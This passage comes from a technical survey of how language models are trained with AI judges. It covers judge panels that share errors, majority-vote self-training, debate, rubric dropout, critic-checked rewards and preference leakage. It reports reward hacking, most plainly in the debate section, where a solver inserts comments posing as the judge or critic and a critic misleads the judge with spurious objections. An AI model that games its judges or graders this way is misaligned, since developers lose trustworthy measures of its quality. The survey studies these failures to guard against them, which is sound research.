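Zhou also proves that the problem remains under any voting rule that never rejects an answer because an extra judge approved it. The proof shows that a panel will accept a wrong answer if every judge is sure to accept it. This is nearly true by definition, and the proof doesn't establish how many such answers there are or whether a different kind of judge, such as one that runs the code, would reduce their number.

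Training a policy against the panel gives better evidence that the judges share a weakness. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the training, but came from the same model family as the policy, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

### Models that make the same mistakes

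Whether a panel helps depends on how different its members' errors are, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a way to measure this. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure corrects for that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

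Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. On questions with ten options, two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 0.4%. If two models with those accuracies actually agree on 82% of questions, their similarity is about 0.49. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their top choice.

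Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The effect also appeared across model families, so it is broader than preference leakage, which requires some relation between the models. It can occur without any preference for similar writing, because a judge that treats a false claim as true will mark answers containing that claim correct regardless of which model wrote them.

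The more troubling result is that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by grouping 130 models by accuracy and comparing each with models from other developers in its group. If the trend continues, panels of strong models, such as the panel of frontier models that Mahmoud and colleagues used to audit rubric training, will offer less protection than their size suggests. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models now about two years old, and it doesn't establish why the errors converge. Zhou's later measurements show errors shared across model families on free-form mathematics, though they don't extend the trend.

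Differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explained most of this pattern, but a weaker correlation between similarity and gain (−0.35) remained after they controlled for accuracy.

### Making the judge answer first

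Zhou first tried to fix this with a more careful prompt, which told the judge to work out its own solution before giving a score and to turn down any answer it was unsure about. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, even though the same model solves 93% of these problems when it works alone. Zhou attributes this to anchoring. Because the judge has already seen an answer, it checks whether that answer looks right and doesn't really redo the work.

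The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and to pass the candidate only if the two matched. The judge could still see the candidate throughout. On the same 128 questions, the false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. Hiding the candidate from the judge worked equally well, and with it hidden the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers on the full test set.

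The reason is simple. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

f ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong)

For a judge that is right 93% of the time, the limit is 0.07. The careful prompt's rate was 0.719, about ten times the limit, so the judge can't have been comparing the candidate with its own independent answer.

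Zhou also used the judge that couldn't see the candidate to assign rewards in self-play. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

These results are stronger evidence for the procedure as a whole than for anchoring as the sole cause. The committed judge differs from the careful one both in writing its answer first and in having to follow a strict matching rule. In further runs with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved first had its reasoning mode on and could use up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

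A bigger limitation is that the judge has to be able to solve the problem. In the word-problem experiment, the policy and the judge were the same network, but the policy was right 20% of the time and the judge 93%, because only the policy was kept from reasoning properly. The judge's answers were in effect an answer key with 7% errors. A model that judges itself under equal conditions has no such advantage. If it can solve 30% of the problems, the bound allows a false-positive rate of up to 70%, and the actual rate depends on how often the policy and judge make the same mistake. The programming test showed this limitation. With 16 candidates per problem, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

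The method also works only on tasks where good answers should match. If the judge first wrote its own list of five obscure artifacts for the museum exhibit and the policy picked five others, the difference would not show whether the policy's list was good. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that the judge might commit to a rubric or a set of tests rather than an answer.

Self-judging doesn't always inflate the pass rate. Zhou repeated the self-play five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no real change in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. With a Qwen judge that solved each problem first, none of three runs showed inflation, but one of those seeds had shown none under the ordinary judge either.

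### Agreement as a reward

A model can also reward itself without judging its answers. It answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers to each problem. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new competition problems as one trained with the true answers. On all three, its accuracy peaked at about double its starting level. But on DAPO, the largest and hardest set, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, while the model trained with true answers kept improving slowly. The agreement reward jumped at the same time. By the end, the self-trained model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost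 every problem.

The early gains come from making the model's most common answer more frequent. Suppose a model is right in 45% of its attempts, but its most common answer is right on 60% of problems. Training it to agree with itself moves its accuracy toward 60%. On the remaining problems, it becomes more consistently wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the answer that was most common at the start tends to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), most rewards that a model derives from its own outputs, including its confidence, have the same sharpening effect.

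This explains a plateau but not a collapse, which happens because the problems share one network. A policy that answers every question with the same number always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward. All the answers in a group then tie, so the reward does not move the policy away from that number. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models many problems trained together and finds that the coupling between them can cause collapse. It also finds that a second kind of coupling, in which sharpening on some problems carries over to others, can protect against collapse.

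Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They held back 1% of the training problems with true answers and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every other test set.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable, and the model did about as well as with updated majorities.
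- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse considerably, even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself, which takes no labels.

The success of the fixed answers suggests that wrong labels are less dangerous than labels the policy can change. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. When majority voting supplied the answers instead, only the Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved. A general Qwen model gained on science questions at first, but converged on a single output after about 500 steps.

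Rahman and colleagues also found that Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed to learn from majority voting, could do so after fine-tuning on the worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems. It learned much more if it had been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone didn't help. The reasoning traces had all led to correct answers, so the model could learn without an answer key during reinforcement learning partly because someone had used one earlier.

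Other work tries to make the vote more reliable. *Co-RL* (2026) warns that a reward drawn from the policy being trained can reinforce its biases, and trains a varied group of models together instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several safeguards, including one that activates when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the answers the model already tends to give.

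### What separates the successes from the failures

The results of SIGMA and Zhou's experiment need not conflict, because they measured different things. In SIGMA, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the trained model behaved better and did not report how often its judge was wrong. Zhou measured the judge's errors in a setting where the policy neither improved nor got worse. A model can improve even while its judge makes more errors. When Simonds and colleagues trained their model on simple integrals, it kept improving although its judge accepted a growing share of wrong answers.

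The clearest difference is in the information the judge had. In the successful cases, something other than the answer's appearance constrained the verdict, such as a sum the judge could check or a rubric about particular facts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) constrains the judge most tightly. Its policy, a coding agent, ranks its own attempts, but only among attempts that all passed or all failed the tests, so its ranking can't make a failed attempt count as a success. This improved average accuracy on three benchmarks, and random rewards of the same size did not reproduce the gains. By contrast, Zhou's ordinary judge had only the question and a tidy wrong answer, and was not required to work anything out.

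The model's existing abilities also mattered. A majority vote or a committed answer is only as good as the model's ability to solve the problem, and a policy that is mostly right makes few errors that could be mistaken for correct answers. SIGMA's model could already follow its specification when given the text, and mainly had to learn to do so without it. Self-judging seems better at making existing abilities dependable than at adding new ones, although the rise from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as judge shows that a policy can surpass its judge's own abilities when answers are easy to check.

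The amount of training also matters. Zhang and colleagues ran one round, while the majority-vote model improved for hundreds of steps before it collapsed. Nobody has yet shown that SIGMA's gains would last through several rounds in which each new model designs and judges the next one's training.

None of these conditions is a guarantee. Countdown answers are trivial to check, yet the policy still exploited three of the four judge prompts. Zhou estimates the risk before training by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate. The score is 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51, for Qwen3-4B with reasoning off, and about 0.31 for the programming test. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, so its score could not exceed 0.13, and its pass rate drifted less from its accuracy when it trained on its own judgments. The score ranks settings by risk but doesn't predict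 the size of the gap between pass rate and accuracy. Calculating it also requires a sample of independently marked answers, so even a developer who wants to train without labels needs a few to estimate the risk.

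## Training methods that make the judge harder to exploit

A KL penalty mostly delays reward hacking. Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading helps only when the judge can solve the problem. Other methods show the judge an opponent's objections, vary which criteria count, or send the most serious objection to an outside checker.

### Debate

In debate training, two players argue in front of a judge that might not be able to assess the answer alone. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had one network of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class play both players. As the solver, it answers a competition-style mathematics problem. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues that the answer is wrong. The judge, a frozen, weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes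 for its answer, and the critic's is the remaining share, so a 6–2 vote for the solver gives it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players can reason privately first, but the judge never sees that reasoning.

The table gives the best accuracy on held-out problems for each kind of reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
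| True answers | 77.3% |

At peak accuracy, the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's reward and training on the true answers. That gain is only two percentage points, based on four runs with the critic and three without. It matters more that accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued with the critic, but fell without it. A developer can't locate the peak without true answers, so the 72.6% reached without the critic can be identified only in hindsight.

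Without a critic to oppose it, the solver learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn these tricks, though it still took unproven shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

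The critic behaved less well. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but received no reward for doing so, and late in training it rarely did. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and demanded a verdict in bold capitals. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so a dishonest critic does no harm if the solver still learns to answer correctly.

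The critic does harm if it wins whether or not the solution is correct. In early runs without word limits, the critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. The limits are crude, since a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will end in judge hacking unless the designer restrains the players.

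The experiments also included a much weaker judge, which could not reason before voting and had to answer in under 50 words. With this judge, letting the solver write a rebuttal brought accuracy close to that of the standard judge without a rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the standard judge. Two simpler remedies failed. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

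Debate also slows training. Only half of each batch trains the solver, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who concurrently trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, also with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems and had a tight limit on its reasoning. Neither team has tested whether this explains the difference.

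The solver's accuracy can rise even when the critic misleads the judge. Suppose the critic has made the judge so harsh that it accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still receive more reward on average, so the solver can still improve. That advantage disappears if the critic gets the judge to reject correct and wrong solutions equally often.

Whether the critic needs training is also unclear. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this in 2026 without updating any weights. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated which solutions would win as the solver and the critic each selected more strongly for the judge's approval. On programming and formal proofs, adding an ordinary critique reduced judge hacking, but selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference.

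In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that selecting among 10 or 20 samples puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the solver can learn how the critic tends to respond. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems and says its results don't settle the question. On the formal proofs, letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

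*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debate as a source of reward labels, again without training the debaters. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### Withholding criteria at random

Rubric dropout changes only how the judge's verdicts add up. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, start from the observation that a fixed rubric is an easy target. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well organised", every training step reinforces it. They therefore leave out a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria at every step, always keeping at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest:

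r(y) = Σ mₖwₖzₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

As before, wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the answer meets it. The new term mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 otherwise. The method scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same criteria, so that none scores lower just because its criteria were harder. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

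Averaged over many steps, each criterion keeps its relative importance, so a shortcut keeps its relative advantage but gains it less reliably. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than that of broad improvements, though they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout should offer less protection against a template that satisfies many generic criteria.

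Qwen3 models were trained on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They were then tested on two benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | f = 30% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
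| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout, like debate, helped mostly after the peak, but unlike debate it only reduced the decline. The 8B science policy fell 21.5 points from its best score without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria withheld. Stopping training at the peak would have helped much more, since even the policy trained without dropout had once reached 67.5. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller medical differences could be due to chance. Withholding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than withholding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

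Rubrics often state a requirement more than once. If three criteria all ask for clear structure, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight, and otherwise the remaining criteria still reward the same habit. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It beat independent dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, a published method that gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers. Its medical score late in training was 27.0, compared with 28.2 with no intervention. They suggest that these are often the criteria the policy is currently learning to exploit. A reward that separates answers well gives the policy more to learn from, but it may also teach the policy the exploit.

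Dropout can't compensate for a criterion missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for such gaps before training by simulating how a policy would exploit the rubric, and repairs them. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the rubric during training, using the policy's own answers. *RubricArmor* objects that updates of this kind respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown.

### Checking the critic's objections

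In a debate about the museum list, a critic could object that the bronze mask doesn't exist, but a judge without a catalogue could only consider how convincing the objection sounds. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an external validator to check the critic's objections. The policy writes an answer, and the critic names one specific thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input that would crash a program. The validator checks only that objection. If the critic is right, it gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Both models learn from the results through DPO.

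The critic picks the criterion an answer is most likely to fail. If it always found a failed criterion when there was one, a single check would be enough. The method therefore depends on how well the critic chooses. If one of an answer's 20 claims is false, checking a claim at random misses the error 95% of the time.

Wu and colleagues used RLAC to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies, with facts checked against Wikipedia. The share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for a method that checks every claim and 72.3% for training with a conventional reward model. RLAC required about 77,000 checks, and the exhaustive method about 439,000. The same fact-checking tool was used in training and in the final evaluation, so any errors it makes affect both, but looking up claims leaves less room for taste than a judge's overall impression.

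In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the method relied on both the validator's verdicts and continued training of the critic. When the validator gave random verdicts, the policy ended up less accurate than before training. With a frozen critic, 82.5% of the policy's claims were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% reached with a critic that kept learning. A developer comparing only these percentages would have chosen the frozen critic, but the policy trained with it achieved the higher percentage by saying less. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy trained with the learning critic stated 21.6.

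On programming, RLAC's average gain over running a fixed set of tests was under one point. It trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Much of the reduction in tests comes from using fewer problems, since the number of tests per problem fell only about fourfold. Here too, the share of a frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell, from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

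### Critics that change with the policy

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a study of training agents with written feedback, also found that freezing the critic lowered final performance. The paper attributes the drop to changes in the agent's mistakes during training, which a frozen critic increasingly misdiagnoses.

Creative writing has no validator to check such a critic's judgments. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a critic for feedback that the policy can use. The critic comments on a draft and the policy revises it. GPT-OSS-120B then reads the task, the draft, the comments and the revision. It gives a high score if the comments found a real weakness, the policy acted on them, and that aspect of the text improved. DPO trains the policy to favor its better revisions over its first drafts. Training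 alternates between the critic and the policy for three rounds.

On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

| Critic used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 75.4 |
| 8B critic, trained once | 76.0 |
| 8B critic, retrained with the policy | 76.7 |

Training on revisions produced most of the improvement, even with a fixed critic. Retraining the critic added 0.8 points before rounding, and some of that gain may have come from the fresh drafts and revisions that the policy in that run also received each round. Three human annotators compared outputs on 50 prompts without knowing which policy wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the policy with the retrained critic on 36 prompts and the one with the fixed critic on 5. This is good evidence that the writing improved. It is less certain that the method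 resists exploitation, because the same judge supplied the critic's reward throughout and three rounds may be too few to expose the judge's weaknesses.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) retrains the model that writes the rubric. This model sees a set of the policy's current answers and writes yes-or-no criteria to tell them apart, which a frozen verifier then applies. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns

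v × (1 − v)

A criterion that half the answers meet earns the maximum, 0.25, and one that they all meet earns nothing. But the formula gives the same reward whether the better or the worse half passes. A criterion such as "uses more than three headings" might split the answers evenly and have nothing to do with quality. The rubric writer therefore also earns a reward for criteria that correctly order a separate set of answers whose ranking is already known. It writes the criteria without access to those answers, so it can't tailor the criteria to the ranking.

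With 8-billion-parameter models, this method trained better policies than a 70-billion-parameter reward model did. Tencent now uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in WeChat Search, after tests in which it increased search volume and the time people spent. Those increases show that users were more engaged, but not that the answers were more accurate.

### The risk of drifting together

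The known rankings and the frozen verifier guard against the policy and its evaluator gradually coming to share the same errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also stresses this risk.

Whether the partner gains or loses when the policy scores well affects what training improves. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) formalizes this for agents that train alongside a changing store of skills. Keeping the skills that give the policy its highest score improves the best case but can leave weaknesses elsewhere, whereas if the procedure keeps those that give the lowest score, any later improvement has to raise the worst case. Debate and RLAC use adversarial partners, which lose when the policy scores well, while Kim and colleagues' critic succeeds when the policy's revision does. An adversarial partner isn't enough by itself, as DeepMind found when its critic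 had no word limit.

A retrained critic can also fail while looking accurate. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a critic to tell real reasoning traces from generated ones. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it learned superficial cues within a few hundred steps. It still scored well on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from, so *TraceForge* switched to a critic at least as large as the generator.

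Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, measured another kind of drift, which arises when the same weights serve as both policy and judge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 311 short programming problems, with unit tests as the reward. A second version also learned from its own graded attempts by repairing failed programs and choosing the better of two. After five rounds, this version's KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times that of the version trained on tests alone. It solved 77.1% of problems on HumanEval, a benchmark not used in training, compared with 79.6% for both the other version and the original model. After a sixth round, its pass rate on the training problems peaked, but its HumanEval score was still below the original model's.

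The difference on HumanEval is about four problems out of 164 in a single run, so the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for drift. The policy did not exploit a judge, because the tests determined the reward. The likely cause is interference between the two tasks. Separate weights for policy and critic would avoid this but use more memory.

### What each method needs

| Method | Outside information needed | Extra cost | Tasks tested |
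|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | None beyond a weaker judge | Critiques and slower training | Competition mathematics |
| Rubric dropout | A rubric for each prompt | Almost none | Medical and scientific questions |
| RLAC | A tool that can check one claim or test | Training a critic, partly offset by fewer checks | Biographies, programming |
| Critic retrained with the policy | A much larger judge | Feedback, revisions and alternating training | Creative writing, research reports |
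| DynamicRubric | Ranked answers and a frozen verifier | Training a rubric writer | Open-ended questions, search answers |

The table can't rank these methods because none of the studies tests its method against the others, and their scores are on different scales. Kenton and colleagues and Yang and colleagues kept measuring quality after it peaked, so their experiments test resistance to exploitation most directly. The work on retrained critics and rubrics mainly shows that the final policies are better.

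Debate needs the least outside information, which makes it attractive for tasks that nobody can check. So far, however, the evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking comes from mathematics, where a judge can work through a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to tell from sound argument on subjective questions. They propose testing debate on such questions with a stronger model in place of an answer key, which would work only if the critic's misleading arguments don't also mislead the stronger model. RLAC avoids that problem when a tool can settle the critic's objection. Dropout adds little enough overhead to be used in most rubric-based training, but quality still fell with it, so a developer would need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop training.

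## Bias when the evaluator is related to the generator or the training judge

Developers often get their measure of quality from yet another language model. If that model is related to the one that wrote the training data or supplied the reward, it may overrate the policy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and distinguished three ways in which a generator and an evaluation judge can be related:

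- Same model: one model writes the training data and later grades the student trained on it.
- Inheritance: one of the two is a fine-tuned version of the other, or learned from its outputs.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes of one line of models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and probably share much of their design and pretraining data.

An evaluation judge can be related to the training judge in the same ways it can be related to the generator, but the training judge shapes the policy through its verdicts rather than through text it writes.

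### The preference leakage score

A high mark from a related judge proves little by itself, because the student may deserve it. Li and colleagues therefore compare two students under two judges. Generator A writes the training data for student A, and generator B does the same for student B. The students then answer the same benchmark questions, and each generator judges which answers are better. Suppose the win rates are as follows:

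| Judge | Student A wins | Student B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 60% | 40% |
| Generator B | 45% | 55% |

For each student, the calculation is

excess = (win rate from its own generator − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

Student A averages 52.5%, so its excess is 7.5/52.5, or 14.3%. Student B averages 47.5%, so its excess is 7.5/47.5, or 15.8%. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two, about 15%. When the students are evenly matched, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which here is 60 − 45 = 15 points.

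The score does not rise just because one student is better, since both judges see the same answers. But it can't show which judge is biased. If people also preferred student A 60% of the time, generator A would be a fair judge and generator B's bias would account for the whole 15%.

### How much preference leaks

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used base models without instruction tuning as the students, to avoid preferences picked up from other models' data. The table gives the leakage scores, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 general instructions.

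| Generators, which also judged | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both pairs with high scores include Gemini. Either Gemini was an unusually biased judge, or GPT-4o's and Llama's judgments were so similar that neither model favoured its own student over the other's. A small human check supports the first explanation. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to their majority votes, Gemini was the most biased toward its own students and Llama the least.

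To save money, the follow-up experiments used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The results show how leakage varies across conditions, but the amount of leakage is probably higher than for a typical pair of models.

| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
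| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, the fine-tuned students generated the training data for a new generation of Mistral students. The original generators favored these new students almost as strongly as the first ones. A developer could therefore use data from a little-known open model and still produce a student that GPT-4o overrates, if the open model had been trained on GPT-4o's output.

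The same-series test used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and the different-series test used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the low score in the last row to differences in design and training data. But the older judges are also weaker, and random mistakes pull win rates toward 50%, which would lower the score even if the bias were the same.

Leakage also rose with the share of the training data that came from the related generator. Li and colleagues tested shares from 10% upward and found no threshold below which leakage disappeared. The smallest student models showed the most leakage, perhaps because they learn little from their teachers beyond frequently repeated features such as formatting.

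Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4 as judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT outputs an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did on the LMArena leaderboard, but three models are too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Learning from text and learning from verdicts

The leakage score was 23.6% for fine-tuning, 5.2% for DPO and −2.7% when the student only had a few of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that DPO leaks less because training on pairs reduces memorisation. Another explanation is that the DPO students never trained on the generator's writing. They first learned from human-written answers, then wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one. The experiment changed both the algorithm and the information that reached the student, so it can't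 separate the two explanations.

It also did not test online reinforcement learning, where judge-policy circularity matters most. The DPO students received one round of verdicts on one batch of answers. A small preference can compound over the many rounds in GRPO, so leakage there could well exceed 5.2%.

In Kim and Choi's experiments, judges passed on a preference for an animal to the student through GRPO. The transfer stopped when they removed only the part of the reward on which their two judges differed. They did not measure how favourably a related judge would grade the student. The HealthBench regrade in *Judging the Judges* comes closer to measuring this, but it includes only two policies trained with a GPT judge.

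### What the judge responds to

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Li and colleagues tested whether judges recognise their students in the same way. The three judges had to decide whether an answer came from their student, or which of two answers did. They were right between 30% and 53% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. Yet BERT, a much smaller language model, identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time after training on labelled examples, so the students' answers evidently contained recognisable traces of their teachers. Asking a judge whether it recognises a model is therefore a poor test for leakage, because the judge could favour those traces without identifying their source.

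To identify the traces, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers judged | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
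| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style and formatting therefore account for a good part of the leakage in the first pair and less in the second. However, any rewriting by Qwen makes the two students' answers more alike, which could lower the scores regardless of which feature Qwen was told to remove. Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher for writing and programming.

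### When a judge prefers its own answers

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. It can occur without a student model, but it is hard to measure for the same reason as leakage. A strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, where correctness could be checked. The most informative comparisons had exactly one correct answer. For mathematics problems in this group, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

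A judge can be right most of the times it chooses its own answer and still usually choose that answer when it is wrong, because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that only one answer is correct in each of 1,000 comparisons, and that the judge's own answer is correct in 960 of them. If the judge chooses its own answer in 950 of those cases and in 34 of the other 40, then 96.5% of its choices of its own answer are correct, but it also chooses its own answer in 85% of the cases where that answer is wrong. Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong may be rare on a leaderboard, but they are much more common in training on hard prompts.

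Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to grade it. It might then vote for any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, kept the opposing answer the same, and asked the judge again:

self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

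If a judge chooses its own wrong answer 60% of the time and another model's wrong answer 54% of the time, its self-preference is the 6-point difference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting the rate for the other model's wrong answers, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was often larger in bigger models. On multiple-choice questions, it was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B.

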